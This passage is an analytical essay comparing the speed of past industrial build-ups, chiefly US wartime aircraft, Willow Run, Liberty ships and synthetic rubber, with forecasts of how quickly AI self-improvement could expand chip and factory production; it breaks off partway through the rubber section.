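# How fast complex industries have been built, and what that suggests about the speed of AI self-improvement

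## The question and how to measure an industrial build-up

Many forecasts about advanced AI depend on how soon an AI could command new factories, robots and chips if it became far more capable than people. AI systems are software, so they can write code and draw up plans, but people or robots have to build the machines. One way to guess how long this would take is to look at how long past industrial build-ups took when capable people had plenty of money and were in a hurry.

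In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for AI progress so fast that years of advances fit into months or less. A partial version of this feedback already exists. The paper cites figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in which the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself,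 though it seems to be getting stronger.

### Which kinds of AI progress wait for factories

AI can speed up its own development in several ways, some of which require far more building than others. The usual classification comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

In the software loop, which requires no construction, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways of using existing chips, and the improved AI then works on the next improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects that combine in this loop. A more capable AI can take on more kinds of research task, and a more efficient one gets more research out of the same chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months. Adjusting a model after its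 main training takes much less time.

The chip technology loop covers the research and design work that makes chips better. This work happens at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing of the finest chip patterns. A new design can go into production at an existing chip factory, or fab, within weeks. But a few thousand better chips would not change much, and making as many as are already in use takes longer. Davidson and colleagues guess about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has recently doubled about once a year. If the improvement is in the lithography machine instead of the chip, ASML has to build the new machine and a chipmaker has to install it before it can print any chips.

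Companies already use AI for parts of this work. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* gives the example of Google, which described in 2023 how it used AI to arrange components on its own AI chips. In *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Peddie reports that Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that two Google researchers launched in 2025, aims to cut chip design from years to weeks. Peddie also notes critics' reply that such methods work only on narrow tasks. Even if the startup succeeds, the fab still has to make the chips.

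In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running more fabs. More chips help even if the software stays the same, because developers can train larger models and run more copies of them at once. The delay in this loop comes from building the fab, which takes years.

Industrial growth beyond chips includes robots, mines, power stations and the factories that supply them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which robot factories build more robot factories. Forethought expects this to start later and run more slowly than the software loop, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that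 a new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years, not counting the time for permits.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time a loop takes to complete one cycle its "generation time". Ord's examples range from seconds for improving the software wrapped around a model, to months for improving a model's main training, to decades for designing a successor to EUV lithography.

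These delays could shrink. Davidson and colleagues expect the fast loops to produce better AI first, and that AI would then shorten the slow loops, for instance by inventing quicker ways to build fabs. Chan and colleagues are less sure that even generally superhuman AI would speed up technological progress much, because it takes time to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. Past build-ups are some of the only evidence on how much intelligence can shorten a construction schedule.

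### The argument from history

People who argue from history tend to start with one vivid case. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Alexander writes that it was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. He credits near-unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. In the AI case, he expects the superintelligence to provide the talent, investors to provide the money, rivalry with China to win government support, and the AI companies to be rich enough to buy whatever factories they need. *AI 2027*, the scenario he worked on, then supposes that a superintelligence could do in one year what 1940s officials did in three. Alexander says he is sceptical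 of that step.

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Choose a build-up in which a capable organisation had money and urgency, and find out how long it took.
2. Divide the time into its parts, such as design, permits, construction, waiting for machines, training workers and getting the line to run properly.
3. For each part, ask what an AI would do faster, and what it would lack that the earlier organisation had.
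4. Add the parts up again. The new total might be half the old one, or a tenth, or longer than the original.

The division into parts matters because making one part much faster can shorten the whole project by much less. Suppose a plant takes 12 months to design and plan, then 24 months for construction, machine deliveries and getting the line running. An AI that did the design and planning ten times faster and changed nothing else would cut the total from 36 months to 25.2. Even instant design and planning would only cut it to 24. To finish in 12 months, the AI would also have to cut the physical work from 24 months to under 11. It might manage some of that, since a better design can be simpler to build and contain fewer mistakes, but that claim needs its own evidence.

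MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the savings could be large because AI systems could think much faster than people, run in many copies, and be expert in many fields at once. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human research to plan the most useful ones. They accept that some experiments must be done in sequence, and that extra thinking becomes less useful when labour and equipment do not grow with it, but still expect a great acceleration overall.

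Ford, however, already had foremen, suppliers and a trained workforce before it began. An AI in a data centre would have to acquire these by buying, hiring or persuading. Wartime governments could also order whole industries to change what they made. But *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that robots able to do most manual work could be worth far more than anything in the historical cases, so companies would have stronger reasons to clear every obstacle.

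Anyone comparing industries can pick whichever case suits their conclusion. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calls this "reference class tennis". One side cites the fruit fly, whose numbers can double in days, and the other cites a fab that took years. Epoch AI recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies of it there are, and only then estimating the time. Denain and Rivière's study of robots is a useful baseline because it assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion. Any speed-up from AI comes on top of its figures.

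### Measures that fit a bomber plant and a chip fab

Time to first unit is the number of months from the decision to build until the first working product. Time to volume runs from the same decision until the plant reaches its planned rate of output. The period between the first unit and that planned rate is the ramp-up, during which output can be far below the target. Denain and Rivière put current output at RoboFab, Agility's humanoid robot factory, at roughly 150 to 500 robots a year, against a stated target of 10,000. Build times also depend on the start and end points chosen. Denain and Rivière give eight months for Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, but that figure covers only groundbreaking to trial production and leaves out the earlier planning and the later ramp-up.

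The annual multiplier, written *m*, is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If output grows by a steady proportion, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of m^(t/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

For American fighter planes in the Second World War, Denain and Rivière find a multiplier of 2.8, which gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.03, or about 8 months. Before the surge, the multiplier was 1.25, a doubling time of about 37 months.

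| Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 37 months |
| 1.5 | 21 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 2.8 | 8 months |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months |

The same surge can look large or modest depending on the measure. The multiplier for fighters rose by a factor of 2.2, while their doubling time fell by a factor of more than 4. Denain and Rivière compare multipliers when they conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases.

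A doubling time also doesn't show how long each round of building takes. Ord gives an example from AI, in which a loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Likewise, fighter output can double every eight months even if an aircraft factory takes longer than that to build, because output also grows when several plants are started at different dates and car plants switch to aircraft. Fighters also don't build factories, so the doubling time of fighter output is not the time in which an industry could copy itself.

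Output is easiest to multiply quickly from a small starting base, meaning the plants, machines, skilled people and suppliers that exist when the build-up begins. World output of humanoid robots has recently doubled about every six months, but it was only around 16,000 in 2025. Makers of robotic arms produced around 570,000, and their output takes about eight years to double. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend for this reason, since going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. If nobody made a product the year before, the multiplier is undefined because the starting output is zero.

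Supply-chain depth is the number of layers of suppliers that have to appear or expand before the final product can grow. Humanoid robots need cameras, and the world already makes 7 billion a year. They also need precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint, typically 20 to 40 per robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that the existing supply of the scarcest types would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went into robots. Chips have a deeper supply chain, in which Davidson and colleagues include the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines.

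### Why the first unit is slow and the thousandth is cheap

Lead time is the wait between ordering a machine or part and receiving it ready for use. Long lead times can slow a build-up because a finished building can sit idle until one late machine arrives.

Tacit knowledge is know-how gained through practice and not written down. Davidson and colleagues give it as one reason to expect AI to take over chip research later than software research: chip specialists pass much of what they know from master to apprentice, which leaves little for an AI to train on.

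Yield is the share of finished products that work. With the same machines, a fab that makes 10,000 chips has 3,000 to sell at a yield of 30% and 9,000 at a yield of 90%.

The learning curve is the fall in cost or labour per unit as cumulative output grows. It goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane production by the engineer T. P. Wright, and its usual form is

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

where c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(n) the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The proportion saved, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it. For Wright's aeroplanes it was about 20%, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the first aircraft took 100,000 hours of labour, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. Materials behaved differently. Wright's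 figure for them, which *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) gives, amounts to a saving of only 5% per doubling, so the materials for the thousandth aircraft would still cost about 60% as much as those for the first. Some engineers apply the formula to average unit cost instead, as in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), so it is worth checking which cost a published curve describes.

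A curve that fits the data does not show why costs fell. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that the simple formula attributes to experience savings that came from research. Experience is also hard to distinguish from the passage of time when output grows exponentially, a problem that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) analyzes mathematically. The cause matters for a forecast about AI because if research brought the savings, an AI might find many of them before the plant opened, whereas if they came from building the first thousand aircraft, it may have to build that many to get them.

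## American aircraft and cargo ships, 1939–1945

In 1939 the United States built 2,141 military aircraft, fewer than Japan, Germany or Britain. In 1944 it built 96,318. The table shows yearly output from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces (AAF), with the multipliers and doubling times calculated from it. Airframe weight is the weight of an aircraft's structure without its engines, and here it includes spare parts. It tracks the work involved better than a count of aircraft, because a four-engined bomber takes far more labour and metal than a trainer.

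| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Airframe weight, million lb | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | | | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 8 months | 24.6 | | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 7 months | 90.5 | 3.7 | 6 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 9 months | 314.8 | 3.5 | 7 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 14 months | 758.8 | 2.4 | 9 months |
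| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 73 months | 1,101.1 | 1.5 | 22 months |

From 1940 to 1944, the number of aircraft built each year doubled about every 12 months on average, and their total weight doubled about every 9 months. Weight grew faster because the industry shifted from trainers, which made up nearly half of deliveries in 1941, towards bombers and fighters. The average weight per aircraft, including its share of spares, rose from about 4,100 pounds to about 11,400. Germany, by contrast, was concentrating on small fighters, so it built nearly 60% more aircraft in 1944 than in 1943 but only 23% more by weight.

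The multiplier of 1.1 for 1944 understates what the factories could do, because the armed forces cut their requirements after monthly deliveries peaked in March at about 9,100 aircraft. The earliest multipliers are misleadingly high because output started so low. Deliveries of heavy bombers rose from 61 in 1940 to 313 in 1941 and 2,576 in 1942, multipliers of 5.1 and 8.2. The multiplier then fell to 3.7 in 1943 and 1.7 in 1944. For fighters, the AAF statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* give multipliers of 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6 for 1941 to 1944. All are below the 2.8 that Denain and Rivière report for the wartime surge in fighters, so their figure probably covers a different period.

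### What the country had before Pearl Harbor

By the time the United States entered the war in December 1941, its aircraft industry had been expanding for more than two years. Britain and France, which were trying to catch up with the German air force, ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft between the spring of 1938 and September 1939. Britain took over the French orders when France fell, and by September 1940 it planned to buy more than 14,000 aircraft.

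The two governments also paid to enlarge the factories, committing $123 million by February 1941, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American government enlarged its own programme in June 1940. The same history suggests that the expansion they financed brought forward peak American production by as much as a year.

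Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million in January 1941, and to 175 million by December 1943. But when Pearl Harbor was attacked, none of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production through the first year of the war relied on older plants with new extensions. So the large increases in output in 1941 and 1942 came mostly from companies that already knew how to build aircraft and had started expanding in 1939 or 1940.

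The country also had plenty of spare labour. Aircraft plants ran little more than one shift a day in the late 1930s, and about one American worker in seven had no job in 1940. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) puts the industry's employment at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million at its peak in late 1943. Manufacturers found enough workers without serious trouble, partly by dividing the work into tasks that unskilled workers could learn and partly by hiring many more women and Black Americans. Skilled workers and supervisors were much harder to find.

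The car industry was the largest reserve of factories, tools and managers, but it was slow to take up war work. In 1941 it made $3.7 billion worth of cars and trucks, compared with $178 million worth of aircraft engines and parts. No car company wanted to convert its plants while its rivals went on selling cars, so the government financed new plants for them. The companies maintained that only 10 to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, while toolmakers and union leaders put the share at 50%. The government stopped passenger car production at the end of January 1942, and by June the industry was using about 66% of its machine tools for war work. Car companies went on to build well over half of the country's aircraft engines.

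Money didn't remove every delay either. In the summer of 1940 Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, but seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them. Manufacturers refused to sign because Congress had capped their profits at 8% and tax law would have made them deduct the cost of new factories over 16 to 20 years, when the emergency might last two or three. Congress changed both rules in October. Over the whole war the government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

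With all of this in place, a new plant still took years to reach its planned output. These are the AAF's averages:

| Project | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months |
| Switching an aircraft plant to a different aircraft | 28 months |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expanding an aircraft plant already in production | 21 months |

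A new assembly plant took 31 months in total: 18 to produce its first acceptable aircraft and 13 to ramp up production. Converting a car engine plant to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new aircraft engine plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building took to construct.

Companies also had a head start because they had begun designing many of the aircraft before 1939. *The Production Record* gives the time from the start of design to the 500th delivery for twelve combat aircraft. The six designs begun before 1939 took an average of about four and a quarter years, excluding the B-17 bomber, which waited years for a large order. The five begun later took an average of about three years. The P-51 fighter was the fastest, at two years, while the B-29 bomber, the most complex of them, took four.

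### Willow Run

The best-known of the new plants was Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber. It is also the plant in Scott Alexander's argument about AI. Under the plan of late 1940, Ford was only to make 100 kits of parts a month, which two aircraft companies would assemble at Fort Worth and Tulsa. The Army issued letters of intent on 21 February 1941, according to *Chronology*, a dated list of events at the plant, and Ford broke ground on 18 April. In May President Roosevelt approved a programme of 500 heavy bombers a month. The government then enlarged the planned factory by about 200%, so that it could make 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft a month.

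Willow Run completed its first B-24 on 10 September 1942, nearly 19 months after the letters of intent and 17 months after groundbreaking. That was slightly faster than average for a new assembly plant. Production then grew slowly, and the plant had delivered only 24 bombers by the end of 1942. In February 1943, when it had about 37,000 workers, Senator Harry Truman announced that his committee on war production would investigate Willow Run and a new Curtiss-Wright plant because there was "virtually no production at either plant" (Evening Post, *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants*, 1943).

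In April 1943 Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. The AAF confronted the company in August for repeatedly missing its schedules, and in September the AAF's supply command suggested that the government take over the management. The government didn't, and by then output was rising quickly. Willow Run delivered 1,291 bombers in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944.

Willow Run's famous rate of a bomber an hour counts only working hours. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by the Henry Ford museum, dates the rate to April 1944, when the plant finished 453 aircraft in 468 hours, working two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. *Chronology* puts the peak in March, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives a peak of 428 aircraft in August. Counting every hour in April, the plant finished one aircraft every 95 minutes, and over the whole of 1944 it averaged one every 2.2 hours.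 Even so, no other American plant produced as much airframe weight in a year. It took a little over three years to get from the letters of intent to the output of spring 1944.

#### Why the ramp-up took so long

Ford's tooling made the government's design changes harder to carry out. Aircraft companies pressed aluminium sheet into shape with soft metal dies, which they thought were gentler on the parts. Ford used hard steel dies, as it did for cars. These lasted longer and made more precise parts, but the Detroit Historical Society's *Willow Run* notes that they hindered changes to the bomber. The government kept changing it anyway, and each change required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line.

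The AAF needed the changes because crews in combat required more armour, guns and fuel, and an aircraft for the desert required different equipment from one for the Arctic. As a compromise, it let factories build a standard model, and the finished aircraft then went to separate modification centres. The first opened in January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people. An aircraft counted in the output figures could therefore still need from a dozen to many hundreds of hours of work before it was ready to fight. The AAF couldn't risk moving more of these changes back to the assembly lines until the summer of 1944, when production had caught up with its requirements.

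Ford also had trouble keeping workers. Its president, Edsel Ford, told the senators in February 1943 that more than 10,000 had left since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reported that members of Truman's committee blamed the low output on the shortage of workers and the design changes. High turnover was common in the industry. In 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforces.

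Many of these workers had nowhere to live. The plant stood 27 miles from Detroit, and Edsel Ford had expected its workers to live in the city, but rationing of fuel and rubber ruled out the drive. Workers put up tents and parked trailers near the plant, often without sewers or clean water. *Overcoming Fear* attributes much of the high absenteeism to these conditions. Union officials had proposed a town for the workers in 1941. The federal housing agency announced one of 6,000 homes in May 1942, despite opposition from a nearby township whose officials feared a bloc of union voters. In August the War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials, cut the plan to 2,500 homes, and in October the union asked for temporary buildings instead. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments in August, two months after employment at the plant had peaked at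 42,506.

Output at Willow Run then tripled while the workforce shrank to 28,411 by June 1944. Better methods explain part of the gain in output per worker, but the plant also sent some of its work elsewhere, so the gain overstates the real improvement.

#### What Ford did not have to invent

Ford built the B-24 to a design by Consolidated, a manufacturer in San Diego. Consolidated had begun designing it in 1938, flown a prototype in December 1939 and delivered its first production model in June 1941. Pratt & Whitney designed the engines, which Buick contracted to make under licence, and specialist companies made the propellers and landing gear. Ford's task was to turn a working design into one that a moving assembly line could build, and it needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected.

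Consolidated meanwhile kept enlarging its home plant, which offers a useful comparison. *Aircraft and Equipment* gives these deliveries of complete B-24s:

| Plant | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego | 7 | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 |
| Ford, Willow Run | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 |

By the end of 1943 San Diego had delivered 3,644 B-24s and Ford's Willow Run plant 1,315. San Diego had also built more than 1,900 patrol bombers for the Navy. Ford's B-24 total didn't pass San Diego's until 1945, though Ford also shipped 1,893 kits during the war. For the first two years after Pearl Harbor, an experienced, growing plant supplied many more bombers than the giant new one. Some aircraft manufacturers doubted that Willow Run was the quickest or cheapest way to get bombers. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* still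 concludes that the government was right to pay for it, because the existing industry was too small to expand as much as was needed.

### Machine tools, metals and managers

The worst shortage from 1940 to 1942 was of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. The companies that made them were small and specialised and couldn't expand quickly. Almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed the shortage for delays at some point. The Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its tools by 1 January 1942, but had half of them. A late machine at a small supplier could also delay engines or parts, and therefore aircraft, even at a plant that had all its own tools. After Pearl Harbor the government created a pool of common tools to lease or sell to manufacturers, and by the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed. By the middle of 1943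 the country had a substantial surplus.

Aluminium was the next problem. In 1940 the United States had one producer, the Aluminum Company of America, and the government relied on its figures when planning expansion. Estimates of what the aircraft programme would need turned out far too low, and then the President raised the aircraft targets several times. Even when the country had enough raw aluminium, a factory might lack the forgings, tubes or high-strength sheet that a particular aircraft required. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department official responsible for air matters, protested that the Navy was using aluminium for soda fountains and lockers. In March he reported that Ford could double its daily output of aircraft engines if it could get the metal.

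Steel and copper were scarce too, because tanks, ships, ammunition and new factories all needed them at once. At first the government assigned priority ratings to manufacturers' orders. A high rating moved an order up the queue, but officials could give high ratings to more orders than there was metal to fill. Manufacturers who weren't sure of their next delivery also had good reason to hoard.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced in November 1942 and introduced from the second quarter of 1943, replaced places in the queue with fixed quantities of metal. It worked roughly like this:

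1. Each major claimant, such as the Army, the Navy or the agency for merchant ships, added up the steel, copper and aluminium that its programmes would need in each quarter.
2. The War Production Board compared the total with the expected supply, cut the claims until they fitted, and gave each claimant an allotment.
3. The claimant divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares of it down to their own suppliers.
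4. Mills filled orders that came with an allotment.

This forced planners to cut programmes before factories ran short of metal. It also meant that a bomber manufacturer and its landing-gear supplier received metal for the same number of bombers. The plan controlled only three metals, but nearly every weapon needed at least one, so whoever allocated them largely decided how much of everything else got built. *The Production Record* credits the plan with a smoother flow of materials throughout the munitions industry, and reports that after the summer of 1943 the aluminium shortage limited aircraft production only in isolated cases. New smelters and new methods of working aluminium also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the relief came from better allocation. By the end of 1943 supplies were good enough for the government to cancel three new aluminium plants.

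People at the time disagreed about how much the metals mattered. Manufacturers, with the AAF's support, blamed shortages of materials for late aircraft. But Charles E. Wilson, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, told the President in March 1943 that the main cause was bad management. Officials at the War Production Board accused companies of ordering the wrong things at the wrong time and hoarding what they got.

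Good evidence supports the management explanation. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. A study cited in the official history concluded that the time needed to find new managers and turn them into a working organisation was one of the main limits on the speed of the whole expansion. New branch plants made this harder, since each needed its own executives, often hundreds of miles from head office. In December 1942 the head of the AAF told his staff that the new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less. The plants had their buildings and most of their tools, but their organisations weren't ready.

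The United States began mobilising before it entered the war, but it did not fully equip its forces until late 1943 or early 1944, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020). This took so long partly because, as each shortage eased, another took its place.

### How quickly the labour per aircraft fell

In January 1941 the aircraft industry produced 21 pounds of airframe a month for each employee. By May 1944 it produced 96. Longer working hours account for some of the gain in 1941, but later gains came from higher output per hour.

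*The Production Record* also gives the labour hours per complete airframe for several aircraft. The hours include subcontractors' work, so a company couldn't improve its figure just by sending work out. Combining these hours with the number of aircraft each plant had delivered gives a rough learning rate for each.

| Aircraft and plant | Hours each, Jan 1943 | Hours each, Jan 1944 | Total built by end of 1942 | Total built by end of 1943 | Saving per doubling |
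|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber, Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | 1,456 | 3,796 | 37% |
| B-24 bomber, Consolidated, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | 1,299 | 3,644 | 30% |
| P-38 fighter, Lockheed, Burbank | 14,800 | 9,600 | 1,471 | 3,684 | 28% |
| P-47 fighter, Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | 517 | 3,543 | 27% |
| C-46 transport, Curtiss, Buffalo | 113,000 | 49,500 | 46 | 399 | 23% |

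Cumulative output of the B-24, for example, grew by a factor of 2.8, or about one and a half doublings, while hours fell by 42%, a drop of 30% per doubling.

All five rates are higher than the 20% that Wright found for aeroplanes before the war. The same twelve months brought new machine tools, moving assembly lines and steadier supplies of aluminium, so the higher rates don't show that wartime workers simply learned faster.

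### Liberty ships

The effect of practice is easier to study in cargo ships, because many shipyards built nearly the same vessel repeatedly. The Liberty ship was a simple cargo steamer adapted from a British design. American yards built about 2,700 of them between 1941 and 1945.

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months to build, from keel laying in April 1941 to delivery at the end of December. By 1943 the average was around six weeks. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, owned by the industrialist Henry Kaiser, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel. That was a publicity exercise for which workers had prepared large sections in advance, and ships were never normally built that fast.

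Labour per ship fell by much less than building time, from more than a million hours for early ships to about half that. Yards saved time on the slipway by welding together big sections elsewhere and lifting them into place, so some of the work moved to before the keel was laid. An estimate of how fast production can improve would therefore be much higher if it used the Liberty ships' building times instead of their labour hours. Allan Searle's *Productivity Changes in Selected Wartime Shipbuilding Programs* (1945), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that labour per ship fell by roughly 12 to 24% with each doubling of a yard's output.

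Economists later attributed these savings to practice, as a classic case of learning by doing, because they assumed that the ship, the yards and their equipment hardly changed once production began. Peter Thompson checked archival records for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) and found that the yards kept adding capital, such as cranes and welding equipment, throughout the programme. When he accounted for this added capital, the estimated effect of experience was considerably smaller.

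Thompson also found that some of the apparent productivity gain came from lower quality. Welded Liberty hulls sometimes cracked, and a few ships broke apart. A yard that rushes its welds uses fewer hours per ship, which looks like higher productivity if defects aren't counted. Experience still mattered in Thompson's account, but less than the raw fall in labour hours suggests.

The same caution applies to the aircraft figures. Around 61% of the AAF's spending on aircraft plants went on machinery and equipment, much of which arrived while labour hours were falling. The factories' hours also exclude work done at the modification centres.

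### Did the war make manufacturing more productive?

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field argues that total factor productivity across American manufacturing as a whole fell between 1941 and 1945. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Field calculates its growth by subtracting the growth that extra workers and equipment would explain from the growth in output.

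Field's explanation is that the war pushed companies from products they had made for decades into ones they barely knew. Shortages then left workers and machines idle part of the time, and companies hoarded scarce materials. The loss of natural rubber from Asia made matters worse. In Field's view, learning on the new products only partly made up for these problems.

Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) reaches a much more favourable conclusion from records of individual aircraft plants. Ilzetzki uses changes in military strategy, which raised demand for some kinds of aircraft more than others, regardless of how well a particular plant was doing. This avoids the problem that the government might have sent its orders to plants that were already improving. Higher demand raised productivity, most of all in plants that were already short of capacity. Those plants improved their production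 methods, contracted out more work and worked to reduce absenteeism. A plant with spare capacity had less reason to change, because it could meet a bigger order by hiring more people and using its idle space.

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Suppose a worker who made $100 worth of cars a day moves to a bomber plant and at first makes $40 worth of bombers a day, then $80 worth two years later. Productivity in the bomber plant has doubled, as in Ilzetzki's data, while productivity in manufacturing as a whole has fallen by 20%, as in Field's. Willow Run was an extreme case. In early 1943 it had 37,000 people and produced hardly any bombers, but a year later it had the highest output of any aircraft plant. Field's measure is the better guide to how much productivity an economy loses when it switches suddenly to unfamiliar products, and Ilzetzki's is the better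 guide to how a plant responds after the switch.

Neither result settles whether producing more units lowers their cost. In peacetime, falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell more. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used the war to get around this problem, since the government ordered weapons based on need, largely regardless of price. Output of different products also rose and fell at different times, which helps separate the effect of experience from that of time passing. The paper attributes about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general improvement over time that would have happened without it.

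The average price of a B-24 fell by 43%, from $379,162 in 1939–41 to $215,516 in 1945. If the B-24 was typical, building thousands of them would explain only about half of that fall, and the rest would have come from things like better tools, materials and methods.

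## Synthetic rubber and the Manhattan Project

The aircraft and shipping programmes expanded existing industries. In 1941, by contrast, American companies made hardly any general-purpose synthetic rubber and no plutonium. Three years later the country was making most of its own rubber, and its first plutonium reactor was running. Each build-up cost roughly $2 billion in 1940s dollars.

### How the United States lost its rubber

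Before the war, almost all American rubber came from plantations in Southeast Asia. Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and most of the plantations soon afterwards, which cut off 97% of the American supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). The country had used 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941. Its stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' use at the 1941 rate.

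The government made the rubber stockpile last by rationing petrol nationwide and limiting drivers to 35 miles an hour, to save tyres rather than fuel. The *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs* (Wilson, 1945) estimated that the stockpile had provided two years to develop a substitute.

The government could have started earlier. Standard Oil of New Jersey told military officials about synthetic rubber in January 1939, and by November 1940 a plan based on its proposals was moving ahead. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled it in February 1941 because he saw no emergency that would justify the expense. A month later he offered the four biggest tyre companies money for one small plant each. He offered nothing for plants to make butadiene, the main ingredient, and nobody had started building one when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The industry therefore took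 over a year longer to reach volume production if we count from the 1940 plan instead of the crash programme of early 1942.

### What chemists already knew

The Americans chose an existing synthetic rubber, Buna S, which the German chemical company IG Farben had developed for tyres. It combines about three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene, a liquid. Germany used about 5,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1938 and 90,000 in 1943. The Soviet Union had been making its own synthetic rubber for more than ten years, using butadiene from grain alcohol.

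Standard Oil had acquired a share in the German patents through deals with IG Farben in the late 1920s. Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for a Senate committee, describes German experts visiting American tyre companies in 1938 and 1939 with test results, finished tyres and advice on mixing the rubber. The tyre companies also did their own research. Goodyear made synthetic rubber a full-time project in 1933 and tested an American-made synthetic tyre in 1937, according to the Library of Congress' *The Synthetic Rubber Project*.

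American companies already sold styrene, but they had little experience with butadiene because it had no commercial use other than in synthetic rubber. Standard Oil had a preferred process for making butadiene from petroleum but hadn't tried it on a large scale.

### Shared patents and a common recipe

Competing patent claims could have held up the whole programme. Time magazine reported that the American owners pooled their patents in a government company, Rubber Reserve, on 19 December 1941, after pressure from the Justice Department. On 26 March 1942 the government and the industry agreed on a common formula. Then the work went roughly like this:

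1. The government paid for the plants and owned them. Private companies designed, built and ran them, and received their costs plus a fee.
2. Oil and chemical companies built plants for butadiene and styrene.
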